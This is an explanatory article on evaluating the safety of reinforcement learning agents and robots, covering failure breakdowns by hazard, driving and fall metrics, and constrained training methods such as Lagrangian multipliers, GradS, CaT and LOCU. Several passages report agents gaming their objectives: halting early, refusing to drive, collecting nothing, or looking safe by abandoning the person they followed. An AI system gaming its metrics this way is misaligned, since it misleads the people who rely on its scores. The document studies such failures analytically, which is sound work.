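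The new formula can still reward stopping early if infractions don't occur at a steady rate. A car that has driven 90% of a route perfectly has 90 points. If it continues through a difficult junction and finishes the route, but hits a pedestrian on the way, its score drops to 50. A system that could predict the collision would score higher by parking before the junction, although most people would also prefer it to park in that case.

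Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which multiplies route completion by the penalty per kilometre, $I$, instead of by the accumulated penalty. The score then rises in proportion to the distance driven. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this score for long routes and keeps the official score for shorter ones.

### How bad each failure was

The rules so far treat all failures of one type alike, but a long violation can be more dangerous than several short ones with the same total cost. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each batch of episodes that the agent collects during training, they calculate

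$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

where $d_\tau$ is the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the length of that episode. EMCC is the average over many batches. In their illustration, two agents cross a forbidden zone and incur similar total costs, but the longest run is 8 steps for one and 3 for the other.

EMCC separated two training methods, CPO and WCSAC, that both averaged a cost of 0.11 per step over the whole of training in the hardest version of a simple navigation task. In the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's worst violations took up a much larger part of an episode. The true gap may be wider, because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and taking the longest run out of ten tends to raise EMCC. This effect could mislead a reader in a comparison where the method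 with more episodes per batch had the higher EMCC. Each result also rests on only three training runs.

A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. A third method, TRPO-Lag, scored 0.19 in the same period because its agent took the shortest path, straight through the forbidden zone. Its finished policy had an average cost of 9 per episode, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost.

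Brief gaps in contact also affect the result. The walking robot in the earlier example touched the wall for 7 steps, lost contact for 2 and touched it for 5 more, so its longest run is 7 steps. If its hand had stayed on the wall throughout, the run would have been 14 steps.

Duration is a poor measure of a fall's severity, because most of the damage may happen in an instant. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a two-legged robot to fall softly. They started it in unstable positions that lead to a fall, so counting falls would not have distinguished a good policy from a bad one. They measured the largest impact force on any part of the body, along with the mean force.

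They also weighted the robot's parts by how easily they break. Earlier experiments had damaged the head most, then the shoulders and elbows, so during training an impact on the head counted four times as much as one on the pelvis or legs. Shoulders had a weight of 3 and elbows 2. These weights describe damage to this robot, so an evaluator concerned about bystanders would need different ones.

In a separate simulation, Strauch and colleagues treated a battery pack on the robot's back as the fragile part and gave it a weight of 5. The median force on the battery fell from 36 N to zero. The 95th percentile, the level that only the worst 5% of falls exceed, fell from 3,322 N to 811 N. The median alone shows little of this improvement, because the battery took little force in a typical fall even before the change. The published comparison gives forces only for the battery, so it doesn't show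 whether the robot protected it by landing harder on something else.

### One number and its parts

A single score lets readers compare many systems quickly and gives developers a clear target. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) built a reinforcement learning reward that closely follows CARLA's driving score. The agent earns reward for progress along the route, lesser violations such as speeding scale this reward down, and a collision ends the episode. Completing the route without an infraction therefore gives the best possible reward and score.

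The new reward was compared with an older one that adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. When each training update used a small batch of experience, the older reward did better, with a driving score of 34 against 21. With a batch four times as large, the new reward reached 38 and the older one only 2. Because the older reward was a sum, the agent could make up for a low score on one term with higher scores on the others. On many routes it learned not to drive at all, because a stationary car still scored well on position and direction.

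The main objection to a single score is that people disagree about the weights. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses CARLA's current coefficients unchanged. According to *LangProp* (2024), Longest6, another set of CARLA routes, gave stop signs a factor of 1.0, so running one carries no penalty. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes, also reports the share of routes that a car completes with a perfect score, which requires no weights. By that measure, a route counts as failed in the same way whether the car misses a stop sign or kills a pedestrian.

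Policies with similar scores can also drive very differently. Two of the reinforcement learning policies that Jaeger and colleagues trained had driving scores of 33 and 31, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On average, the first completed 90% of each route and the second 63%. The first must therefore have lost much more of its score to infractions, and someone choosing a policy for a street with pedestrians would want to know which infractions it committed.

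The remedy is to publish the score together with its components. CARLA lists the rate of each type of infraction per kilometre, and *TransFuser* (2022) reports those rates beside the driving score. Jaeger and colleagues include columns for collisions with pedestrians and vehicles. Their table shows that a rule-based planner with a score of 73 completed every route and had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.00, so almost all of the 27 points it lost were for other infractions.

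When the rate for each hazard is reported separately, readers can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes. If one policy has a lower rate for every hazard, it scores better under any positive weights, so disagreement about severity doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, as with policies C and D, readers can calculate the relative weights at which the ranking flips and consider whether a reasonable person could weight the hazards that way.

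Listing the failures alongside the score also lets readers check the arithmetic, which they can't do from the score alone. The sample result file in CARLA's current rules lists one red-light violation and a departure from the route, which ends the run but carries no penalty of its own. The car completed 25.4% of the route, and the file gives a penalty of 0.8 and a score of 20.32. Running one red light should give a penalty of 0.71 under the current formula, or 0.70 under the older one, and a score of about 18. The sample may be out of date.

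## What failure breakdowns have shown about learned policies

### Two kinds of fall on a staircase

Montenegro, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Steps*, tested a walking policy on simulated stairs and counted two kinds of fall. Riser falls involve contact with a riser, the vertical face of a step, and balance falls are all the others.

The robot was a Booster T1 humanoid. Its policy was trained with PPO, first on flat ground and then with target footholds up to 15 cm above or below the foot the robot was standing on. The policy receives readings of the robot's joints and orientation, but no camera images. A separate planner supplies the target position for each foot.

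Each staircase had five steps up, a landing and five steps down, and the same policy attempted each staircase 100 times. These are the results for steps that measured 0.30 m from front to back:

| Step height | Success | Riser falls | Balance falls | Average foot-placement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | 95% | 3 | 2 | 5.9 cm |
| 0.10 m | 76% | 19 | 5 | 7.1 cm |
| 0.11 m | 60% | 40 | 0 | 8.1 cm |
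| 0.115 m | 52% | 34 | 14 | 9.0 cm |
| 0.12 m | 56% | 39 | 5 | 8.3 cm |
| 0.125 m | 38% | 47 | 15 | 9.5 cm |
| 0.13 m | 12% | 70 | 18 | 10.8 cm |

Between 0.10 m and 0.13 m, the number of failures rose from 24 to 88, and riser falls made up 51 of the 64 extra failures. That points first to foot clearance, the height of the swinging foot above the edge of the step. The success rate alone would also be consistent with a robot that kept toppling backwards, which would need a different repair. Both kinds of fall became much more common, so their shares hardly changed, with riser falls making up 79% of failures at 0.10 m and 80% at 0.13 m.

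Montenegro and colleagues explain that on a short step the foot has to rise almost vertically, so a small error sends it into the riser. A longer step leaves more room. Their tests support this: on steps 0.13 m high, riser falls dropped from 70 to 23 when the step length increased from 0.30 m to 0.375 m. The policy and step height stayed the same, but the walking speed did not, because the robot steps at a fixed rhythm and had to walk 25% faster on the longer steps.

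Balance falls rose from 18 to 31 over the same range, and the paper attributes this to the wider stance that a longer stride requires. But the two kinds of fall are competing risks, so a drop in riser falls leaves more robots on their feet to have a balance fall. We can allow for this if we assume that both rates stay constant along the route. The number of falls of kind $k$ that a robot would have per run, if someone set it back on its feet after each fall, is then roughly

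$$\Lambda_k = -\ln(S)\,\frac{n_k}{n}$$

where $S$ is the share of episodes that succeed, $n_k$ is the number of falls of that kind, and $n$ is the number of all falls.

| Step length (height 0.13 m) | Success | Riser falls | Balance falls | Estimated riser falls per run | Estimated balance falls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 m | 12% | 70 | 18 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| 0.325 m | 6% | 80 | 14 | 2.39 | 0.42 |
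| 0.350 m | 19% | 58 | 23 | 1.19 | 0.47 |
| 0.375 m | 46% | 23 | 31 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The estimated balance rate barely changes with step length, so longer steps may not have harmed the robot's balance. The extra balance falls may have come entirely from robots that would have tripped first with shorter steps. The estimate would be wrong if most balance falls happened early in the run, before the robot could trip. A log of the step at which each robot fell would show whether they did.

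The explanation fits better on a spiral staircase where each step turns by 10 degrees. At a step height of 0.13 m, lengthening the steps from 0.35 m to 0.375 m lowered success from 28% to 17%. Balance falls increased from 17 to 37, and their estimated rate, by the same calculation, increased from 0.30 to 0.80 per run. Riser falls dropped from 55 to 45, but their estimated rate stayed at 0.97. The longer steps probably did nothing to prevent tripping at this height, and more robots lost their balance before they could trip.

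### What would confirm the clearance problem

A foot can hit a riser because it rises too little and catches the step it is climbing onto, or because it lands too far forward on the correct step and hits the next riser. Only the first is a clearance problem. The average placement error grew from 7.1 cm on the 0.10 m steps to 10.8 cm on the 0.13 m steps, which fits the second explanation. However, a robot that trips also misses its next target, so the falls may have caused some of that error.

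Engineers could distinguish placement errors from low foot clearance by logging which riser the foot hit and how high the toe was on impact. They could also move the planner's targets a few centimetres back from the next riser, without retraining the policy. If most of the riser falls disappeared, placement was the problem. To test clearance, they would have to retrain. The reward already encourages the robot to lift the knee of its swinging leg at least 25 cm above the target foothold. They could raise that margin, train several policies with each setting, and see whether riser falls become less common while the placement error stays the same.

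Even eliminating all riser falls would not make the robot reliable on the hardest of the 0.30 m staircases. If balance falls kept occurring at the same rate, about 65% of episodes would succeed, compared with 12% now. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 12% to 82%. Montenegro and colleagues also tested the policy on ramps, which have no risers to hit. With 0.30 m steps on the steepest ramp, all 100 episodes ended in a balance fall, though the policy had never stepped on sloping ground during training.

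The paper doesn't state the rule that separates the two kinds of fall. If the robot brushes a riser, takes two more steps and topples, either label is defensible. A usable rule might count a fall as a riser fall only if the robot touched a riser in the last second before falling, though a different time window would move some falls from one category to the other.

### Similar success rates, different faults

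The policy succeeded in 47% of episodes on one staircase and 46% on another. On the first, with steps 0.35 m long and 0.125 m high, it had 34 riser falls and 19 balance falls. On the second, with steps 0.375 m long and 0.13 m high, it had 23 riser falls and 31 balance falls. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.04 for the difference in the mix of falls. This p-value overstates the evidence, because searching a table of 40 staircases usually finds such a pair. The two driving policies from Jaeger and colleagues similarly had nearly equal scores but very different route completion.

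A breakdown can also show that the policy is not at fault. Montenegro and colleagues had a robot cross a 6 m square area with randomly placed traffic cones. A search program planned the footsteps, and the policy carried them out.

| Cones | Success | Falls | No route found in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 15 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 20 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The walking policy fell once in 300 episodes, and all ten failures among 20 cones came from the planner. The engineers would therefore do better to give the planner more time or a faster search method than to retrain the walking policy. Someone who saw only the drop from 99% to 90% might start with retraining.

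The three outcomes add up to 100% in every row, so the table has no separate category for episodes in which the robot hit a cone and kept going. The planner rejects any footstep that overlaps a cone, but a knee or a hand could still hit one. If that happened, the episode may have been counted as a success.

### The same navigation models on three bodies

In *Beyond Isolation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four navigation models in simulation on three robots: NVIDIA's wheeled Carter, Unitree's four-legged Aliengo and Unitree's two-legged H1. Each episode combined at least two tasks, such as finding an object and then following a person. The paper describes only one model, PoliFormer, as trained with reinforcement learning. The models decide where to go, and separate controllers trained with reinforcement learning move the robots' legs.

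The success rates are too low to support many conclusions. PoliFormer succeeded in 0.98% of episodes on the wheeled robot, 1.00% on the four-legged one and 1.08% on the two-legged one. These rates are consistent with a single success in about 100 episodes on each robot. The highest success rate for any model on any robot was 8.74%.

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds:

- "drift", in which the robot reached the target but left again
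- "stuck", in which it reached the goal but did not declare that it had finished
- "premature stop", in which it stopped before it was near the target
- "fall"

Falls made up 60 to 80% of failures on the two-legged robot but were rare on the wheeled robot, where most failures were "stuck" or "premature stop". The four-legged robot had a more even mix.

The wheeled robot's few falls came after collisions rather than from a loss of balance. "Fall" therefore refers to a different hazard on each robot, which matters when comparing them. The paper gives neither a count of these falls nor the method used to identify their cause. It also has no category for collisions, so a robot that hit the furniture and stayed upright would appear under one of the other three kinds of failure or as a success.

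Sun and colleagues conclude that the same faults in a model's decisions produce different failures on different robot bodies. A wheeled base is stable when it stands still, so it hesitates when the model is uncertain, while a two-legged robot has to balance all the time, so the same uncertainty makes it fall. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the failure breakdown that no experiment in the paper tests.

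The robots differed in more than their bodies. The camera was 0.56 m above the ground on the wheeled robot, 0.22 m on the four-legged one and 1.36 m on the two-legged one, so the models received different images and may have made different mistakes. The routes also differed, with stairs in the four-legged robot's set that the other sets mostly lacked. Each robot also had its own low-level controller. If the two-legged robot fell because its controller failed to carry out sensible commands, the navigation model would not have caused the fall.

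The category names are also confusing. "Stuck" is defined as reaching the goal without signaling arrival, but the name suggests a stalled robot, and the paper's explanation treats it as a form of hesitation or idling. It is also hard to see how "stuck" could be a leading failure on the wheeled robot. By the paper's own figures, that robot came within 2 m of its final goal at any point in only 5 to 11% of episodes, depending on the model. "Stuck" and "drift" together could not exceed that share unless the breakdown also counts the goals of intermediate tasks. Readers can't check because the results appear only as a chart without counts.

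An evaluator could test the claim properly with the benchmark's 1,779 routes that people drove by remote control, which are stored as series of positions. The evaluator could first send these routes to the two-legged robot's controller with no navigation model involved. If the robot still fell in most episodes, the controller would be the main problem. If it rarely fell, the evaluator could add the same error, such as a sudden reversal of direction, to the commands of all three robots at the same point on the same route. The claim would hold if the wheeled robot then idled and the two-legged robot fell.

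### Safe because it left

A smaller breakdown in the same paper covers moments when the person the robot was following stopped walking and the robot should have waited. Sun and colleagues recorded whether it waited, abandoned the person, came too close or overshot. They give only percentages, but the smallest counts that fit them are easy to work out.

| | Waited | Abandoned the person | Came too close | Overshot | Smallest number of pauses that fits |
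|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 81.8% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0% | 44 |
| Uni-NaVid | 29.4% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 5.9% | 17 |
| OmniNav | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| MTU3D | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 8 |
| PoliFormer | 13.3% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% | 15 |

PoliFormer never came too close to the person, while the human operators did so in about one in six pauses. The second column shows that PoliFormer kept its distance because it had usually stopped following the person. Its zero is therefore little evidence of how it would behave near people, and a table with only the first column would make it look safer than a careful human.

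The samples may also be smaller than the 24 runs per system in the NavWAM comparison. If there were 15 independent pauses for PoliFormer, zero intrusions would still be compatible with a true intrusion rate of up to 18% (one-sided 95% bound).

### Still and moving hazards

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared training methods in the same tasks with different hazards, using *GUARD*, a benchmark built partly on Safety Gym. In one set of tasks, a robot has to reach a series of goals in an area with eight static danger zones. In another, eight "ghosts" move slowly towards the robot. Both sets use the same rule for calculating cost.

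The first comparison used TRPO, which ignores cost. For every type of robot, TRPO's cost was higher with ghosts than with static zones. The comparison was controlled, since the robot, task, number of hazards and cost rule stayed the same. But the higher cost doesn't show that the policies were worse at avoiding ghosts, because a ghost keeps coming back and so gives the robot more encounters than a static zone does. Each set of tasks also had its own newly trained policy, so the result doesn't show how a policy trained among static zones would cope with moving hazards.

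Zhao and colleagues then compared seven methods that do take cost into account, using a simple point-shaped robot. They report that most of these methods behaved more safely with ghosts than with static zones, and conclude that the methods are resilient to harder hazards. Their measure was

$$\text{normalised cost} = \frac{\text{cost of the method}}{\text{cost of TRPO}}$$

and the denominator also rises when the hazards start to move. Suppose that TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 20 and a safer method's cost rises from 5 to 8. The normalised cost falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although the safer method now incurs 60% more cost than before. A lower normalised cost shows that a method removed a larger share of TRPO's cost, but the robot may still have spent more time in danger.

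Averaging over robots obscured another difference. According to the paper's overall summary, hierarchical methods, which add a layer that corrects unsafe actions, can reduce cost more than the other safe methods, but a later comparison by category ranks them last for safety. The results for individual robots help explain the conflict. Hierarchical methods did well on the robot arms but struggled to learn safe behaviour on the ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors. The benchmark therefore supports different conclusions for robot arms and walking robots.

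GUARD's formal definition allows several costs, but each ready-made task contains one type of hazard. Readers can compare tasks with static zones to tasks with ghosts, but they can't see how a single policy trades off the two. In a room with four of each, a separate cost for each type would show whether a robot was escaping the ghosts by driving through the static zones, as it might.

### Hazards that the agent has to see

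*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six vision-based tasks built from the video game Doom, in which the agent has to recognise hazards in first-person images. Each task has three levels of difficulty. Six training methods were run on every level for 500 million steps, with five random seeds each. Each task has only one safety constraint and one cost, so the results can be used to compare hazards across tasks but not within a task.

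Even those comparisons need care, because the costs have different units. In one task the cost is the number of harmful items the agent picks up, and in another it is the health the agent loses by standing on lava, so equal costs in the two tasks are not comparable.

The Collateral Damage task shows why a cost also needs a measure of exposure. The agent stands still and fires rockets at moving enemies, and its cost is the number of neutral characters it kills. Each enemy killed earns one point of reward, so the published average reward is also the average number of enemies killed.

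| | Enemies hit, level 1 | Neutrals killed, level 1 | Neutrals per enemy, level 1 | Enemies hit, level 3 | Neutrals killed, level 3 | Neutrals per enemy, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 78.6 | 41.1 | 0.52 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 2.42 |
| PPOPID (adjusts the penalty to meet the cost limit) | 43.3 | 5.0 | 0.12 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 0.34 |

PPOPID's total cost was about 5 on both levels, but on level 3 it killed nearly three times as many neutral characters for each enemy it hit. That level has fewer enemies, more neutral characters with less health, and longer distances. PPOPID hit far fewer enemies there, so someone who needed it to hit 40 enemies on level 3 could not rely on that total.

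In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects medical supplies and has to avoid harmful items, a method that subtracts cost from reward averaged a cost of 0.02 and a reward of 0.01 on level 3, so it had learned to collect almost nothing, good or bad. PPOPID showed a milder, temporary form of this behavior on level 1. Maps of the agent's position during training show that it first met the cost limit by moving less, and later learned to collect more while staying within the limit.

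Tomilin and colleagues also tested a possible cause directly. In Precipice Plunge, the agent has to descend a cave without falling far enough to hurt itself. When they added the distance to each surface to the images, PPO's reward on level 2 rose by 34%. Because they changed only the input, this is good evidence that judging depth was part of the difficulty. But reward in this task measures how far down the agent gets, and PPO ignores injuries. Repeating the experiment with a method that tries to avoid injuries, and counting the injuries, would show whether poor depth perception causes the harmful falls.

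One HASARD task does involve two kinds of harm, but it merges them. In Detonator's Dilemma, the agent shoots explosive barrels near neutral characters, and its cost at each step is

$$C = n + 0.04\,\Delta H$$

where $n$ is the number of neutral characters killed and $\Delta H$ is the health that the agent itself loses. One death therefore counts as much as 25 points of the agent's health. On level 1, PPOPID had an average cost of 5.25 per episode. The agent starts with 100 points, so if it can't regain health, its own injuries can add at most 4 to that total. The average number of deaths could then be anywhere from 1.25 to 5.25 per episode. An agent near the lower end would need to learn to stand farther from the barrels, while one near the upper end would need to learn to wait until the neutral characters had moved away.

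## Training with a separate limit for each hazard

If an evaluation finds too many collisions but an acceptable number of falls, engineers can retrain the policy with a separate limit for each. The training algorithm then has to raise the reward while keeping both collisions and falls within their limits, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The most common approach subtracts a penalty for each hazard from the reward and adjusts the weight of each penalty during training.

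### A price for each hazard

The price of cost $i$ is a number $\lambda_i \ge 0$, known as a Lagrange multiplier. With $J_r$ for the expected return, $J_i$ for the expected total of cost $i$ and $d_i$ for its limit, the algorithm works with a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the algorithm holds the multipliers fixed and changes the policy to increase $L$, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with $\lambda_i c_i$ subtracted from the reward at each step. In the second, it updates every multiplier:

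$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_i - d_i)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive learning rate. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives this rule for one multiplier, and *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) gives a version for several multipliers, all starting at zero. A multiplier rises while its cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. The maximum keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward the robot for failing.

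Suppose each step the walking robot spends on the floor adds 1 to the fall cost, and each step it spends in contact with an obstacle adds 1 to the collision cost. An average episode has a fall cost of 2 and a collision cost of 23. Both multipliers start at zero, and $\eta$ is 0.05.

| | Cost | Limit | Cost minus limit | Multiplier after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 2 | 5 | −3 | max(0, −0.15) = 0 |
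| Collisions | 23 | 10 | 13 | 0.65 |
| Both pooled | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The robot meets the pooled limit, so it has nothing to correct. With separate limits, each step of contact now reduces the reward by 0.65, while falls still have no penalty beyond the reward the robot loses by falling. If the collision cost drops to 18 by the next update, it is still 8 over the limit, so the multiplier rises again, to 1.05.

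Tightening the pooled limit to 15, the sum of the separate limits, would not fix the problem. The pooled multiplier would rise to 0.5 and penalise both hazards equally. The robot could then meet the limit with a cost of 14 for falls and 1 for collisions, although 14 is nearly three times the separate limit for falls.

If training converges, the multiplier $\lambda_i$ is roughly the return that the policy would gain if the engineers relaxed limit $i$ by one unit, by a standard result in optimisation. A multiplier of zero means that the limit is not reducing the policy's return.

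Training doesn't always settle, because the multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, even when the cost is already dropping quickly. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the penalty may be much too high. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case as "bang-bang" behaviour. For a fixed policy, $L$ is a straight line in $\lambda_i$, so the exact solution for the multiplier is zero if the cost is under the limit and the largest permitted value if it is over. Small update steps make this behaviour less extreme. PID methods, such as the PPOPID algorithm in the Doom tasks, set the multiplier from the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change in cost, so the multiplier can start to fall before the cost reaches the limit.

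The algorithm also has to predict each future cost from the robot's current state. According to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), Lagrangian methods for legged robots need a separate value function to make this prediction for each constraint, and training becomes less stable as the number of constraints grows.

### Limits that overlap or conflict

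Yao and colleagues, who proposed the worst-case score for several limits, also studied how the penalties interfere with each other during training. For each cost, the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise that cost fastest. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Yao and colleagues call two constraints redundant if the similarity of their gradients is at least a threshold $\kappa$, and conflicting if it is at most $-\sigma$.

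One example is a car drifting out of its lane towards another vehicle. Steering back reduces both the lane-keeping cost and the collision cost, so those constraints are redundant. In the same situation, a minimum-speed rule conflicts with lane keeping. These relationships depend on the current policy and can change during training.

Redundant constraints make the policy too cautious because the algorithm penalizes nearly the same mistake twice. Conflicting constraints can leave the policy stuck near its starting point, since any move that lowers one cost raises another. Yao and colleagues note that averaging the gradients should, in principle, still lead to the best policy. These problems arise because the agent has to learn by trial and error.

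Their remedy, gradient shaping or GradS, changes how the algorithm uses the cost gradients in each update:

1. Put the constraints in random order and keep the first.
2. Go through the others in turn. Keep a constraint only if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any already kept.
3. Pick one of the kept constraints at random.
4. Multiply its gradient by its multiplier and by the fraction of constraints kept, and use only that gradient to reduce cost in this update.

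Suppose there are three costs, for crossing a boundary, going too fast and going too slowly. The similarity is 0.9 between boundary and high speed, −0.6 between high and low speed, and −0.3 between boundary and low speed, with $\kappa = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. If high speed comes first in the random order, it excludes the other two, and the algorithm uses its gradient at one third of full strength. If boundary or low speed comes first, both stay, and the algorithm uses one of their gradients at two thirds of full strength. The order changes at every update, so the algorithm doesn't leave out any constraint permanently.

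The published steps of GradS do not check whether a limit has been exceeded. In the walking robot's case, GradS could pick the fall constraint, whose multiplier is zero, and make an update with no penalty for collisions. If the two constraints were redundant at that moment, GradS could even keep the satisfied one and exclude the violated one.

Yao and colleagues compared GradS with three simpler rules: adding up all the penalties, picking one constraint at random, and penalising only the constraint with the largest violation. These are their results for a simulated car that earns reward by driving in a circle, trained with PPO and Lagrange multipliers. The two-limit task has boundary and high-speed costs, and the three-limit task adds the low-speed cost. A worst cost above 1 means the car exceeded a limit.

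| | Reward, two limits | Worst cost ÷ limit | Reward, three limits | Worst cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All penalties | 137 | 0.61 | 18 | 3.13 |
| One at random | 233 | 1.85 | 211 | 1.85 |
| Largest violation only | 166 | 0.81 | −7 | 5.99 |
| GradS | 221 | 1.04 | 199 | 0.62 |

In the task with two limits, adding up all the penalties kept the car far below both limits but gave up a good deal of reward. In the task with three limits, the policy trained this way failed at the task and was also unsafe. GradS kept most of the reward in both tasks and only slightly exceeded a limit in the two-limit task.

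The advantage was less clear elsewhere. For a rolling ball with two limits, GradS exceeded a limit by 3 to 20% with each of the four learning algorithms it was built on. In a harder task, where a car has to reach a series of goals, GradS earned a reward of 31 with two limits but only 2 with three. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and some of the runs differed widely.

### Constraints as Terminations

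*CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), by Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), turns each violation into a chance that the robot's future reward ends, instead of using multipliers. The simulated robot keeps walking, and only the learning signal changes.

Let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which the robot violates constraint $i$ at a given step, and $c_i^{\max}$ a running average of the largest recent violations. The chance of termination is

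$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest chance that constraint $i$ can produce. The algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by $1 - \delta$.

Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by 40% of the largest recent excess, and a joint exceeds its speed limit by 80% of the largest recent excess. If $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25 for both, the chances are 0.10 and 0.20. The algorithm uses only the larger one, so the remaining rewards shrink to 80% of their value. A second step like this would reduce them to 64%. Reducing the torque at that step would not help the robot unless it also slowed the joint, because the joint's speed sets the larger chance.

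The method requires rewards that are never negative. If the robot expected to lose reward in the future, it would benefit from violating a constraint because that would end the losses.

Chane-Sane and colleagues applied the method to Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. They treated three kinds of violation as hard constraints, with $p_i^{\max} = 1$: knee contact, body contact, and excessive force on a foot. For the others, $p_i^{\max}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could make mistakes early and learn to recover. When they made every constraint hard, the robot earned no reward. They conclude that such strict enforcement kept it from exploring and learning.

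On flat ground in simulation, CaT earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The CaT paper's own reproduction of P3O, an earlier penalty method, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The paper then tested three versions of CaT on the real robot. One earned reward for following the commanded speed, another had to follow it as a constraint, and the third applied its style rules, such as holding the body level, on obstacles as well as on flat ground.

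| | Stairs from the front | Stairs sideways | Slope | Platform | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Style rules always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The last row shows that an ill-chosen constraint can make a policy worse. A robot can't climb a platform as high as its own body without tilting, so the style rule conflicted with the task. The version with this rule succeeded least often and exceeded the torque limit most often.

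Torque is the only constraint with published violation rates, so the results do not show how often a knee or the body hit something. The success rates also do not distinguish falls from other failures. Chane-Sane and colleagues report that the version trained with a speed reward often did not proceed on the sideways stairs. It failed in 23 of 40 attempts there, and a safety assessment would require a count of how many of those failures were due to not proceeding.

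CaT is easy to add to existing code and doesn't need a separate value function for each constraint. However, the engineer sets $p_i^{\max}$ instead of a limit on violations, and finds out only after training how often the robot violates each constraint. To keep falls to at most five per 100 episodes, the engineer has to adjust $p_i^{\max}$ by trial and error. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses probabilistic terminations, with separate hard constraints for falls and for strong contact on any part except the feet. It adds a limit on foot impact, because in lunar gravity a hard step could send the robot floating to a dangerous height.

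### Six limits on a walking robot

More recent work treats the limits together in each update instead of sampling one. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, consider only small changes to the policy, for which each cost rises or falls roughly in a straight line. Their algorithm first leaves out any limit that a change of this size could not break. If $R$ is the largest permitted change and $\nu_i$ is the fastest rate at which cost $i$ can rise, limit $i$ can't matter in this update when

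$$d_i - J_i \ge \nu_i R.$$

The algorithm then replaces the overlapping gradients with a set of perpendicular directions, using a method that does not depend on the gradients' order. This makes the calculation more stable when two constraints are nearly redundant. The algorithm still enforces both constraints, whereas GradS would drop one for that update. If the policy is within every limit, the algorithm takes the step that raises reward most without crossing any of them. Otherwise, it looks for a step that reduces every cost that is over its limit without pushing any other cost over. These guarantees hold only where the straight-line approximation is accurate.

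Lim and Yoo tested the method on a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics. In one task it had to walk at a commanded speed while staying within three limits, and in another it had to reach goals among circular hazards while staying within six limits.

| Cost | What counts at each step | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Body tilted more than 15° | Both |
| Height | Centre of mass below 0.7 m | Both |
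| Foot timing | Share of feet out of step with a set rhythm | Both |
| Speed | Faster than 1 m/s, forwards or backwards | Goals |
| Hazard contact | Touching the floor within 0.35 m of a hazard's centre | Goals |
| Energy | Motor power above a threshold | Goals |

Cassie met all three limits when trained with either LOCU or the update rule from SDAC, an earlier method for handling several constraints. Training with a third method, PCRPO, was unreliable. The same pattern held for Laikago, a four-legged robot.

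SDAC's rule failed when there were six limits. Balance and height costs were about 30 times their limits, and their gradients were far larger than those for energy and hazard contact. The calculation then gave large weights to constraints it could barely improve and almost no weight to balance and height, which most needed correcting. Lim and Yoo report that LOCU avoided this. A standard solver did better when they gave it LOCU's perpendicular directions, though the robot still exceeded some limits. This diagnosis required separate costs, because a pooled cost would have shown only that the robot was unsafe.

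The balance cost does not count falls. When Cassie falls, the simulator freezes its state until the episode ends at step 500. If the costs keep accumulating from the frozen state, a fall at step 100 adds about 400 to the balance cost and probably the same to the height cost. One early fall would then outweigh hundreds of brief stumbles, and two of the six limits would largely constrain the same event.

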